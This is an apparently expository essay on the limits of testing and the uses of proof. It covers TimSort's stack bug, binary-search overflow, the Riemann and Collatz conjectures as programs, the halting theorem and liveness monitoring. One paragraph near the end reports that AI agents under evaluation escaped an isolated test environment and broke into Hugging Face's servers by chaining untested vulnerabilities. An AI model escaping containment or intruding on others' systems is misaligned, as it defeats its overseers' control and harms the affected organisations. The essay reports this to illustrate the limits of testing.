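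The figure of 49 came from a pen-and-paper analysis of the worst case. One step of it, a lemma, stated that the relation can never fail at two neighbouring places on the stack. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, were studying how long the routine takes when they found that this lemma is false. Their counterexample has nine stretches:

```
109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7        the relation holds
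109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26    add 26
109, 83, 25, 16, 15, 26      merge 8 and 7
109, 83, 25, 31, 26          merge 16 and 15
109, 83, 56, 26              merge 25 and 31, then stop
109, 83, 56, 26, 2           add 2 (no merge follows)
109, 83, 56, 26, 2, 27       add 27
109, 83, 56, 28, 27          merge 26 and 2, then stop
```

At the end, 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28, so the relation fails at two neighbouring places. Some of these stretches are shorter than Java allows, but multiplying every length by 16 fixes this. The proof of the lemma relied on the lower stretch being the longer one when two stretches merge in this way, but here the routine merges 25 with 31, and 25 is the lower one.

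Auger and colleagues then constructed an array that needs 50 places, one more than Java provided, and the sort crashed again. They also proved that 86 places would always be enough for arrays of the size Java allows. That is more than twice the 39 places that suffice when the relation holds, and Java's developers had already rejected Python's 85 places as "too expensive" in code comments. In their report, OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, they asked the developers to correct the merging instead of changing the stack size again, and this time the developers agreed. Sandoz (2018) reviewed the new code that June in *RFR*. It checks one length further down the stack, and the fix went into Java 11.0.1 and 12.

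### What the passing runs had shown

The single run on 67,108,864 elements disproved the claim that the routine never crashes. The billions of earlier sorts had not confirmed that claim, because each showed only that one input was safe, and there are 2^67,108,864 arrays of that length containing only zeros and ones. After the 2015 patch, Java sorted the array that had caused the crash. This confirmed only that Java could now sort that array, and the 2018 array could still crash it.

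Dijkstra's slogan about testing comes from an argument about this difficulty in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), which he first circulated in August 1969. He considers a circuit in his university's computer that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and although each takes only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Dijkstra concludes that nobody can convincingly show that such a device is correct by looking only at its inputs and outputs. He adds the slogan as a corollary: tests serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

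In its original setting, the remark is an argument for looking inside the program. Exhaustive tests are an exception, as with the eight schedules of the faulty lock, but TimSort has far too many inputs to test them all. A proof based on the routine's code finally settled the question.

### How a finite proof covers every run

An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the program can reach. To prove one, people usually look for an inductive invariant, which every step of the program preserves. A proof that a program never reaches a bad state then has three parts:

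- the condition is true at the start;
- if it is true before a step, it is true after that step;
- it rules out the bad state.

The condition therefore holds after one step, then after two, and so on forever, on every input. The proof is finite because the program's text contains finitely many kinds of step, however often they repeat. Dijkstra's notes give a version for loops. If a relation holds before a loop begins and each pass preserves it, then it still holds when the loop ends.

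The hard part is finding the right condition. For TimSort, "the stack has not overflowed" is too weak, because it is still true when the stack is full and the routine is about to add another length. The proof needs a condition that implies the stack never gets that full.

The corrected routine also checks B, the fourth length from the top. If C ≤ D + E or B ≤ C + D, it merges D with the shorter of C and E. The other steps stay the same. When the lengths are 120, 80, 45, 30, the second condition holds because 120 ≤ 80 + 45, so the routine keeps merging.

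Auger and colleagues give a proof for human readers. Its central condition, which is inductive by itself, is that every length from the fifth down, counting from the top, is greater than the sum of the two directly above it.

**Start.** The stack is empty, so there is nothing to check.

**Merging.** A merge combines two of the top three stretches, and everything below them moves up one place. The stretch that is now fifth was sixth before, and the two above it were fourth and fifth. The merge did not change any of these lengths, so the condition still holds for the fifth stretch and those below it.

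The routine adds a new stretch only after it has stopped merging. By then it has checked that the relation holds for the top four lengths, and the condition covers the rest, so the relation holds throughout the stack. Adding the stretch moves every existing length down one place. The fourth length becomes the fifth, and the routine has just checked that it is greater than the sum of the two above it.

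The old routine fails at the last step because it never checks the fourth length. KeY could not complete the proof for this same case.

The relation rules out the crash. Suppose an array has fewer than 120 elements and a stack with four places is full when the routine is about to add another stretch. Because the relation holds throughout, the four lengths are at least 16, 17, 34 and 52, which add up to 119. The new stretch has at least one element, so the array would need at least 120 elements, which is impossible. The same calculation shows that 39 places are enough for the longest arrays.

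De Gouw and colleagues used KeY to carry out the full proof for the corrected code. The proof has nearly three million steps, and people had to supply about 1% of them by hand. KeY checked this proof, but not the lemma that misled Java's developers, which came from the pen-and-paper part of the work. Android had corrected the merging in a slightly different way, and the researchers proved that version too.

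They proved that the routine always stops without an error. They had originally hoped to prove that it also sorts the list, but they gave up that goal once they found the fault and saw how much work the simpler proof would take. A routine that returned immediately and left the list unchanged would also satisfy the requirement they proved.

### Binary search: a proof about the wrong integers

A proof can also miss a fault that a single test would reveal. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating this with the other half. Jon Bentley used a binary search program as an example in a 1983 *Communications of the ACM* column on writing correct programs, and later in the book *Programming Pearls*. Bentley proved the program correct and tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that it still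 contains a bug, and that Bloch's version for Java had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The bug is in the line that finds the middle:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Here low and high are the ends of the part of the array still being searched. The proof assumes that their average lies between them, which is true of ordinary integers. But Java's standard integers only go up to 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the value is in the upper half. After one step, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is too large, so mid is about minus one billion, and the program crashes when it tries to read the element at that position.

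This can happen only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, a size that Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. Unlike TimSort's fault, this one needs no special arrangement of the data. On a large enough array, a search for a value near the end is sure to reveal it.

Bloch concludes that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct" and that programmers must test it too. A test runs on the actual machine, including its integer arithmetic, whereas a proof applies only if the machine meets its assumptions. Dijkstra had addressed this objection in the same notes, writing that nobody should be surprised if a program that is correct in a perfect world goes wrong on an imperfect machine, and that a proof should therefore state what it requires of the arithmetic. For a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d, he specified exact integer arithmetic from 0 to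 2a. A similar condition on Bentley's program would have limited the size of the array.

Proof tools can also work with the machine's own integers. Toccata's *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL* uses this program as an example, and trying to prove it with such a tool reveals the overflow. KeY lets users choose between kinds of integer, and de Gouw and colleagues rejected unbounded integers for TimSort because the proof would have had little practical relevance. Their choice revealed a possible overflow in one of TimSort's auxiliary routines, which is harmless because TimSort never calls that routine with numbers that would cause it.

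Bloch also had to correct one of the repairs. The original suggestion for C and C++ still added low and high as signed integers, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch changed the line in February 2008, more than a year and a half after publishing it.

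## Two conjectures written as programs: Riemann and Collatz

TimSort always stops, so each test shows what it does on one list. A finite test of a program that runs for ever can leave a question unanswered, even if the program takes no inputs. Some mathematical conjectures are equivalent to claims about short programs. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when a certain search never succeeds, and the Collatz conjecture is true exactly when a certain calculation ends for every starting number.

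### A search that must never succeed

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers s except 1. The hypothesis is that every non-real s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate.

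Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, found a version that needs no complex numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every positive whole number n satisfies

```
σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)
```

The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H₁₂ is about 3.1032, its exponential is 22.2693 and its logarithm is 1.1324, so the bound is 3.1032 + 22.2693 × 1.1324, or about 28.32. The inequality holds by only about 0.32. The gap is much larger for most numbers. For example, the divisors of 13 add up to 14, and the bound is about 31.

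This program searches for a number that breaks the inequality:

```
1  n := 2
2  if σ(n) > Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ), print n and stop
3  n := n + 1, go back to 2
```

"The program never prints" is a safety property. The program has no inputs and no scheduler, so it has only one run, and a tester is uncertain only about the part that hasn't happened yet. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, infinitely many numbers would break the inequality, so the program would eventually print one.

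The bound is linked to prime numbers because the numbers whose divisor sums nearly reach it have many small prime factors, as 12 does. Lagarias explains that if some stretch of numbers contained more primes than the hypothesis allows, multiplying those primes together with suitable exponents should give a number whose divisor sum exceeds the bound. He adds that any such number would be very large, and that its divisor sum would exceed the bound by very little.

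The search can skip most numbers. A number n is superabundant if σ(n)/n is greater than for any smaller number, which is true of 12 but not of 13. *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* (MacArevey, 2026) proves that the bound divided by n increases with n. Now suppose that the smallest number n that breaks the inequality is not superabundant. Then some smaller m has a σ(m)/m at least as large as σ(n)/n, while the bound divided by m is smaller than the bound divided by n. So m also breaks the inequality, which contradicts n being the smallest number that does. The program therefore needs to test only superabundant numbers, but there are infinitely many of them.

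### Twelve trillion checks, and a proof

Mathematicians mostly looked for a counterexample among the zeros themselves. A method that Alan Turing published in 1953 compares the number of zeros a computer finds on the line up to some height with the total number of zeros up to that height, which a formula gives. If the two numbers agree, no zero in that range lies off the line. TME-EMT's *Explicit zero-free regions for the ζ and L functions*, part of an online survey of number theory, cites a check from 1986 that reached a height of 545,439,823. By 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked the zeros up to a height of three trillion, a range that contains more than twelve trillion zeros.

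A conjecture can pass a very long check and still be false. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. For n = 10 the split is exactly half: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number, and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number. The split is equal again at n = 586, and after that the odd group stays larger for more than 900 million values of n. Colin Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, without finding a specific counterexample. Sherman Lehman found one two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, so a test of every n up to 900 million would have found no counterexample.

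For the Riemann hypothesis the matter ended with a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one found with the company's AI model Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics). They had established four things:

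- experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement;
- several separately written programs accepted every step of the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check on university computers, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

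Lean also makes it possible to compare a proof with a finite check. A week before the release, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon, described a project that used Lean to verify the hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. The verification took 240,000 hours of processor time and 240 million lines of code, or 66 million without comments and blank lines. The complete proof is shorter, although it covers every height. Like an invariant, it doesn't deal with the cases one at a time. Together with Lagarias's theorem, the proof confirms that the search program never prints, which running the program could not have confirmed, however long it ran.

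### A calculation that must always end

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple rule for positive whole numbers: halve the number if it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Since 3n + 1 is even whenever n is odd, programs usually do the next halving at once:

```
1  read n
2  if n = 1, stop
3  if n is even, n := n/2, otherwise n := (3n + 1)/2
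4  go back to 2
```

Starting from 3, the program goes through 5, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. *Numerical verification of the Collatz Conjecture* (Elsenhans, 2026) gives the example of 27, from which the program climbs as high as 4,616 and takes 70 steps to reach 1.

For any single starting number, "the program reaches 1" is a guarantee property, and anyone can confirm it by running the program until it stops. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans, 2025) describes a method that can follow the sequence even from a ten-billion-digit starting number on an ordinary PC.

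A starting number could fail to reach 1 by entering a cycle. Each number determines the next, so if the program comes back to a number it has already visited, it must repeat the same loop for ever. Among the negative numbers, for example, −5 leads to −7, then −10, then −5 again. A tester who records the numbers can therefore refute "reaches 1" for such a start after finitely many steps. The rule that no prefix can refute "eventually p" doesn't apply here, because the tester knows how each number leads to the next.

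A starting number could also fail by growing for ever, without any number repeating. However long the tester watches, the run might still turn round and fall to 1, as the run from 27 does. If the rule used 5n + 1 instead of 3n + 1, the run from 7 would seem to grow without limit, but only a proof could establish that it does.

To check all starts up to some limit, a program can work upwards and stop each run as soon as it falls below its start, because it has already checked every smaller number. Only starts of the form 4k + 3 need to be run. An even number falls at the first step, and a number of the form 4k + 1 goes to 6k + 2 and then to 3k + 1, which is smaller than the start if k is at least 1.

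*An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n < 2^N* (Angeltveit, 2026) takes this much further. The last k binary digits of the starting number determine whether each of the first k steps is a halving or a tripling, so a single calculation can settle the Collatz question for all larger numbers that end in the same digits. Angeltveit's program had to examine fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 1.1 trillion numbers up to 2⁴⁰, and it took 21 seconds. Such a check is partly a proof, since it covers most of the numbers without running them.

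*Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reported that every starting number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1. By 7 November 2026, the same project had covered every starting number below 2075 × 2⁶⁰, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, according to *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* (Barina, 2026). Angeltveit estimates that the new method could reach 2⁷⁷ with about the computing power Barina needed for 2⁷¹.

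Checking a finite range also gives a minimum length for any cycle beyond it. Suppose a cycle of k steps exists. Each step divides by 2, and a step from an odd number n also multiplies by 3 + 1/n. The cycle ends where it began, so the product of these multipliers must equal 2ᵏ. If every number in the cycle is huge, each multiplier is barely more than 3, so 2ᵏ must be barely more than a power of 3. Powers of 2 and 3 come that close only when k is very large. According to Angeltveit, a check up to 2⁷⁵ would show that any cycle other than the one through 1 and 2 has at least 2.3 trillion steps. No similar argument rules out a starting number whose sequence grows for ever.

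The Collatz conjecture was still open in early December 2026. Angeltveit considers a proof out of reach with current techniques, and on 1 December theHigherGeometer suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain. One partial result is Lech Mazur's proof, checked in Lean, that some fixed fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps of the original rule, which counts tripling and halving separately. The manuscript, from September 2026, is presented on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics together.

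### "For all" and "there exists"

A single number n that violates Lagarias's inequality would disprove the Riemann hypothesis. But a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might be impossible to recognize. Someone could start from a number whose sequence grows forever, compute the sequence for a century, and still not know that the number was a counterexample.

Logicians describe this difference by the form of the statements. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains two of the forms using a check that a program can always complete. A Σ₁ (sigma-one) statement has the form "there is a w that passes the check". A Π₁ (pi-one) statement has the form "every w passes the check". The letters Σ and Π come from an older notation that treated "there is" as a kind of sum and "every" as a kind of product. A Π₂ statement puts a "there is" inside an "every", as in "for every x there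 is a w such that the pair passes the check".

| Form | Example | Can finitely many checks confirm it? | Can finitely many checks refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁: there is a w | the Collatz program stops when started at 27 | yes | no |
| Π₁: for every w | the Riemann search never prints | no | yes |
| Π₂: for every x there is a w | the Collatz program stops from every start | no | no |

In the first row, w is a number of steps after which the program has stopped, and w = 70 passes the check. In the second, w is a number that might break the inequality. In the third, x is a starting number and w is a number of steps. Refuting the third statement would require showing that one particular starting number fails for every number of steps, which is itself a Π₁ statement.

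The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar point about science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). One working perpetual motion machine would refute the universal statement that no such machines exist, but no number of failed machines can verify it. Finding a white raven would verify the existential statement that white ravens exist, but nobody can search the whole world to refute it. Instances can neither verify nor refute statements that combine the two forms, which John Watkins later named "all-and-some" statements.

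Popper added in a note to the 1959 English edition that the problem comes from a "there is" with no limit on how long one may have to wait. "Every toss that shows heads is followed immediately by one that shows tails" is also an all-and-some statement, but two heads in a row would refute it.

A limit on the number of steps would change the Collatz conjecture in the same way. "Every start n reaches 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps" is a Π₁ statement, because for each n a program can count the steps and compare. It is false for n = 27, where the limit is about 34 steps and the original rule takes 111. Mazur's theorem covers a fraction of the starts, and 27 is not among them. If someone proved that every start that reaches 1 does so within some larger computable limit, then any start still running beyond that limit would be a counterexample, and a finite run could reveal it.

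### Why no search for faults is reliable for every program

For both the Riemann search and the Collatz program, the question is whether a program will ever do a certain thing. In 1936 Turing proved that no machine can answer this question for every machine. His version asked whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, while the better-known halting theorem is about whether a program ever stops.

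No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program stops on that input. Suppose there were such a program, D, which outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever". Then someone could write another program, E, which reads the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. E then loops for ever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs for ever". When E is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D outputs about it, contradicting the assumption that D is always correct.

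A single use of D would settle the Riemann hypothesis. The Collatz conjecture would also be easy to settle, by applying D to a program that itself uses D to check each starting number in turn and stops at the first one that never reaches 1. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never stops.

It also follows that there is no general way to certify that a program runs forever. A program that stops can be shown to stop by its own finite run. Suppose that every program that never stops, and no other, had a certificate that a computer could check. A computer could then run any program while searching through all possible certificates, until either the program stopped or a certificate turned up. This would decide which programs halt, which no computer can do for all programs.

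Testers might still hope that a sufficiently clever choice of inputs would make "no violation found" trustworthy. Kang and Kim prove that it can't, at least not for every program. Their model has a proposer, which can be any program that suggests inputs to try, and a budget, which can depend on the program under test but must be something a computer can work out:

```
for k = 1, 2, ... up to the budget for program P:
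    run P on the k-th proposed input, for the proposed number of steps
    if this shows a violation, answer "unsafe" and stop
answer "no violation found"
```

An answer of "unsafe" is always right, because the test has produced an actual violation. Kang and Kim prove that "no violation found" is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever the proposer and the budget. The proof is short:

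1. Suppose it were wrong for only finitely many programs.
2. Someone could then list those programs in a table and change the answer for each of them to "unsafe".
3. The corrected procedure would be right about every program, so it would decide which programs are unsafe.
4. No procedure can decide this. Take any machine, and build a program that first simulates the machine and then, if the simulation ever stops, commits a violation. This program is unsafe exactly when the machine halts, so the procedure would also decide halting, which Turing's theorem rules out.

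The proof assumes only that a computer can run the proposer, so it applies both to a proposer that lists all inputs in order and to an AI model that has learned from every known fault. Kang and Kim accept that a better proposer finds more faults within the same budget, but the tester still can't distinguish a program without faults from one whose faults have not turned up yet.

Kang and Kim wrote the paper after an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that no test had covered. The incident shows that "no violation found" can be unreliable, but the proposition doesn't explain the incident or estimate how often that answer is wrong. The proof relies on programs that finish an arbitrary calculation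 before they misbehave, and these may be rare among the programs that people write. For ordinary software, a good proposer could be wrong rarely or often, and we can only learn which from experience.

The proposition rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. The proof of November 2026 established that the search program for the Riemann hypothesis never violates its requirement. "This program has a proof of safety" is a Σ₁ statement, so finding the proof is again a search for a single thing that passes a check. The search may fail, because the program may be unsafe, or safe but without a proof in the chosen system of axioms. If the search succeeds, the proof covers every input and every number of steps, subject to assumptions about the proof checker and the machine.

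### How a known time limit would help

The halting theorem applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, like the Collatz program in a cycle. A tester who waits that long can confirm that it never stops, but Kang and Kim point out that nobody can carry out such a check. Even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

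Idealized machines have limits of this kind too. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules, with one row for each of its internal states. There are only finitely many tables with n states and two symbols, so the machines that stop when started on a blank tape have a maximum number of steps, written BB(n). Tibor Radó introduced the study of the machines that reach this maximum in 1962, under the name "busy beavers". For one to five states, BB(n) is 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

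If a five-state machine started on a blank tape is still running after 47,176,870 steps, it will never stop, because every five-state machine that stops does so within that many steps. "Never stops" is a safety property, and here a finite run confirms it.

But the limit itself comes from proofs. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, established the value for five states in 2024. There are about 17 trillion five-state tables, and the collaboration had to prove, mostly in large groups, that each machine either stops within the limit or never stops. It had therefore already proved anything a tester could later learn by running one of these machines up to the limit. No program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, because running each machine for that many steps would decide which machines halt.

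*The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Scott Aaronson, 2020) mentions a machine with 744 states that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Anyone who knew BB(744) could in principle run the machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that the hypothesis is true. In practice, no computer could run for even BB(6) steps, because BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on).

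## A server that must eventually answer every request

Each run of the Collatz program has to reach 1 only once, but a server runs forever and may receive new requests at any time. The requirement "every request eventually gets an answer" therefore has the form "for every x there is a w" within a single run. No finite prefix of a run can show whether this response property holds. Engineers still detect violations by changing the requirement or by using more information than an event log contains.

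### One pending request

Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, include this requirement among the liveness properties that matter for programs such as operating systems, which should never stop. They write it in temporal logic, where □P means that P holds now and for ever, and ◇P means that P holds now or at some time in the future. The obvious formula is

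```
□(request → ◇answer)
```

At every moment, if a request arrives, an answer comes then or later. This is too weak for a server with several clients, because a single answer satisfies the formula for all the requests before it. Numbering the requests solves the problem, with one formula for each number n:

```
□(request n → ◇answer n)
```

Suppose a tester has this log:

```
1  request 1
2  answer 1
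3  request 2
4  request 3
5  answer 3
6  idle
```

Request 2 is still pending, although the unnumbered formula would also treat answer 3 as an answer to it. The run satisfies the requirement if the server now sends answer 2 and nothing else ever happens, but violates it if nothing happens from now on. The run also violates the requirement if the server goes on to answer requests 4, 5, 6 and so on but never answers request 2.

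The tester would have been no better off by stopping earlier:

| Events seen | Pending | A continuation that satisfies the requirement | A continuation that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | nothing | idle for ever | a new request, then idle for ever |
| 1 | request 1 | answer 1, then idle for ever | idle for ever |
| 3, 5 or 6 | request 2 | answer 2, then idle for ever | idle for ever |
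| 4 | requests 2 and 3 | answers 2 and 3, then idle for ever | idle for ever |

A longer log can't prove a violation either. After finitely many events, only finitely many requests can be pending, so the server could still answer them all.

### Why a monitor never reaches a verdict

A monitor is a program that watches another program run and reports a verdict, yes or no, as soon as the events so far justify one. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak from strong monitorability. A property is weakly monitorable if at least one prefix, meaning the events up to some point in a run, justifies a verdict. It is strongly monitorable if every prefix can be extended to one that does.

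The requirement "If the server starts in normal mode, every request gets an answer" is only weakly monitorable. If the server starts in maintenance mode, a monitor can conclude that the requirement holds, but if it starts in normal mode, no later observation can settle whether it does. Without the condition about the mode, the requirement isn't even weakly monitorable, and Grosen and colleagues call monitoring it futile.

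*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a monitor bases each verdict on a finite prefix of a run and never changes it. The paper calls a monitor sound if its verdicts are never wrong. Under these definitions, the only sound monitor for the response property is one that never reports a verdict. Suppose a monitor rejects a run of the server after finitely many events. It would also reject a run in which the same events are followed by answers to all pending requests. That run satisfies the requirement, so the monitor isn't sound. Similarly, if the monitor accepts a run, it would also accept one in which the same events are followed by a new request that is never answered, which violates the requirement. Aceto and colleagues use the same argument for the property that a system recovers only finitely often.

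An observer who knows something about the server may do better. In one of Bollig's examples from 2026, a system can make an error that the observer can't see, but every error eventually leads to a visible signal that never appears otherwise. If a server eventually raises an alarm whenever it loses a request, and never otherwise, an observer will detect every loss. But there is no upper limit on the delay, so the absence of an alarm never shows that the server hasn't lost a request.

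### Setting a time limit

The most common solution is to require an answer within, say, ten seconds. If request 2 arrives at noon and is still unanswered more than ten seconds later, the verdict is a permanent no. Grosen and colleagues point out that the passage of time can produce a verdict without a new event, so the monitor needs a clock as well as the log.

In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that a response within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety", and defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. An artificial example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose a request must be answered within ten seconds, and further events follow its arrival at intervals of 4 seconds, 2, 1, ½, and so on. Infinitely many events occur before eight seconds have passed. The request is never answered, but no prefix shows this because the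 ten seconds never run out. If time always moves past every limit, as it does in reality, each violation has a bad prefix.

The new requirement can fail a correct server or pass a faulty one. A server fails if it would have answered after eleven seconds, but passes if it answers promptly throughout the test and stalls the next day. A server written by an optimizer that aims only to meet the time limit can also pass.

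*Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family* (Decouchant, Ozkan and Zhou, 2023) measured how often time limits raise false alarms. HotStuff is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some are faulty. Its designers proved that it keeps making progress once the network delivers messages within some bounded time. Decouchant and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly selected test scenarios, with time limits equal to the average running time or one or two standard deviations above it. Depending on the limit and the length of the test, between 90.6% and 98.8% of the runs exceeded the limit, and all of these were false alarms.

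The scenarios split the network, often leaving too few computers in contact to reach agreement. A time limit would raise fewer false alarms on a healthy network, but testers split networks because protocols are likely to get stuck then. Longer limits helped only a little. In tests of a simplified version that really can get stuck, raising the limit from 2.2 to 5 seconds cut the share of reports that were false alarms from 97.6% to 77.9%, but increased the testing time from about 39 minutes to 81.

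### Finding a repeated state

A tester who can see the server's whole state may be able to refute the original requirement without a time limit. Take a server with two clients, each of which can have one request pending. Whenever the server gets a turn, it answers client 1 if client 1 is waiting, and otherwise client 2. The only thing that changes is which clients are waiting, so there are four states. One run begins like this:

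```
nobody waiting
client 2 waiting            client 2 sends a request
clients 1 and 2 waiting     client 1 sends a request
client 2 waiting            the server answers client 1
```

After three steps, the server is back in the state it was in after the first. Client 1 and the server can repeat the second and third steps forever while client 2 waits. The three steps therefore refute the claim that every request eventually gets an answer.

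The starving process in the repaired lock is similar. Process A takes the lock, B finds it taken, and A prints and frees the lock. The program is then back in its starting state, and B hasn't printed. An observer who knew nothing about the program couldn't detect this fault with any test. But a tester who knows that the program can always repeat what it did from the same state can detect it in four steps.

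A lasso is a path that leads into a loop. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) explains why searching for lassos is enough when a system has finitely many states. If "eventually p" fails, there is an infinite run in which p never holds. Some state must occur twice in that run, and repeating the part between the two occurrences gives a lasso in which p never holds.

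Biere and colleagues turn a liveness property, such as the requirement that a condition p eventually holds, into a safety property of a slightly larger system. The larger system can save a copy of its state once, at any moment, and it has a flag that records whether p has held yet. Whenever the system returns to the saved state, the flag must be set. One of their examples is a counter that goes from 0 to 3 and starts again, and is required to eventually show −1. If the system saves the state at 0, the counter is back at 0 after four steps and the flag is still not set, which refutes the requirement. They extend the method to every requirement in linear temporal logic, including response properties.

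A step limit at least as large as the number of states would also work, but that number is usually far too large for such a test to be practical.

Saving a copy of the state also takes time and memory, because a system with N states can grow to 2N(N + 1) states. That is 40 for the two-client server but about two trillion for a system with a million states. The increase in time and memory may be smaller in practice. Biere and colleagues tested a protocol that FireWire, a standard for connecting multimedia devices, uses to elect a leader among the devices. On the correct version, their method took up to six times as much time and memory as a specialized liveness checker, and the difference was smaller on a faulty version. Researchers have continued to look for reductions that need less computation. In *Avoiding the Shoals*, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues replace the liveness question with a sequence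 of safety checks.

If the number of states is unlimited, a violation doesn't have to produce a loop. Client 2 might wait while a queue of other requests grows forever, much as a Collatz sequence might grow without repeating a number.

### Which loops count as violations

Suppose client 1 can resend its request while it is waiting, and resending leaves the state unchanged. When both clients are waiting, client 1 could resend its request for ever. In this loop, neither client gets an answer, but only because the scheduler never runs the server. Most programmers would not blame the server for that.

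They therefore assume that the scheduler is fair. Owicki and Lamport describe fairness as giving every process a chance to make progress, whatever the other processes do. *Lasso Detection using Partial-State Caching* (Mudduluru, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a test for loops, in which a loop is fair if every process that could take a step at some point in the loop takes one somewhere in it. The resending loop fails the test because the server could act but never does. The earlier loop, in which client 1 keeps sending new requests and getting answers, counts as a violation because it passes the test: client 1 and the server both take steps, and client 2 can only wait.

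The same program satisfies the requirement if we make a stronger assumption, that anything possible infinitely often eventually happens. In each pass through the earlier loop, there is a moment when only client 2 is waiting and the server could answer it, but client 1's next request always arrives before the server does so. Under the stronger assumption, the server must eventually answer client 2, which rules out the loop. This assumption is reasonable if the timing of client 1's requests varies at random, but not if client 1 runs on a fixed schedule that always puts it ahead.

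The FireWire protocol needs a fairness condition. Two devices may both try to become the leader. Each then chooses a short or a long wait, and they try again if they chose the same one. Without a fairness condition, a checker would report the loop in which they make the same choice forever. Biere and colleagues add the condition that the devices eventually choose differently. Their method uses one extra bit per fairness condition to record whether the loop has met it, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

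A fair scheduler must eventually give the server a turn, but it may first let client 1 resend its request a million times, or a billion. There may therefore be no upper limit on the number of steps a correct server takes to answer, so even a very large step limit isn't guaranteed to be safe.

Owicki and Lamport note that any safety property that holds under fair scheduling also holds under unfair scheduling. A scheduler that has been unfair so far can still be fair from now on, so any bad prefix it produces could also begin a fair run. For the same reason, a tester who dismisses a loop as unfair is assuming that the scheduler is fair, and no test can refute that assumption.

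### Long random runs

The full state of a real distributed system includes the state of every process, the messages in transit and perhaps part of the operating system. Mudduluru and colleagues consider it unrealistic to record all this at every step. Testers can instead look for runs that go so long without progress that they are probably stuck.

Killian, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Life, Death, and the Critical Transition*, built a tool called MaceMC for this purpose. They call a state live if the desired condition holds in it, transient if it doesn't hold but some continuation leads to a live state, and dead if no continuation does. MaceMC searches for dead states as follows:

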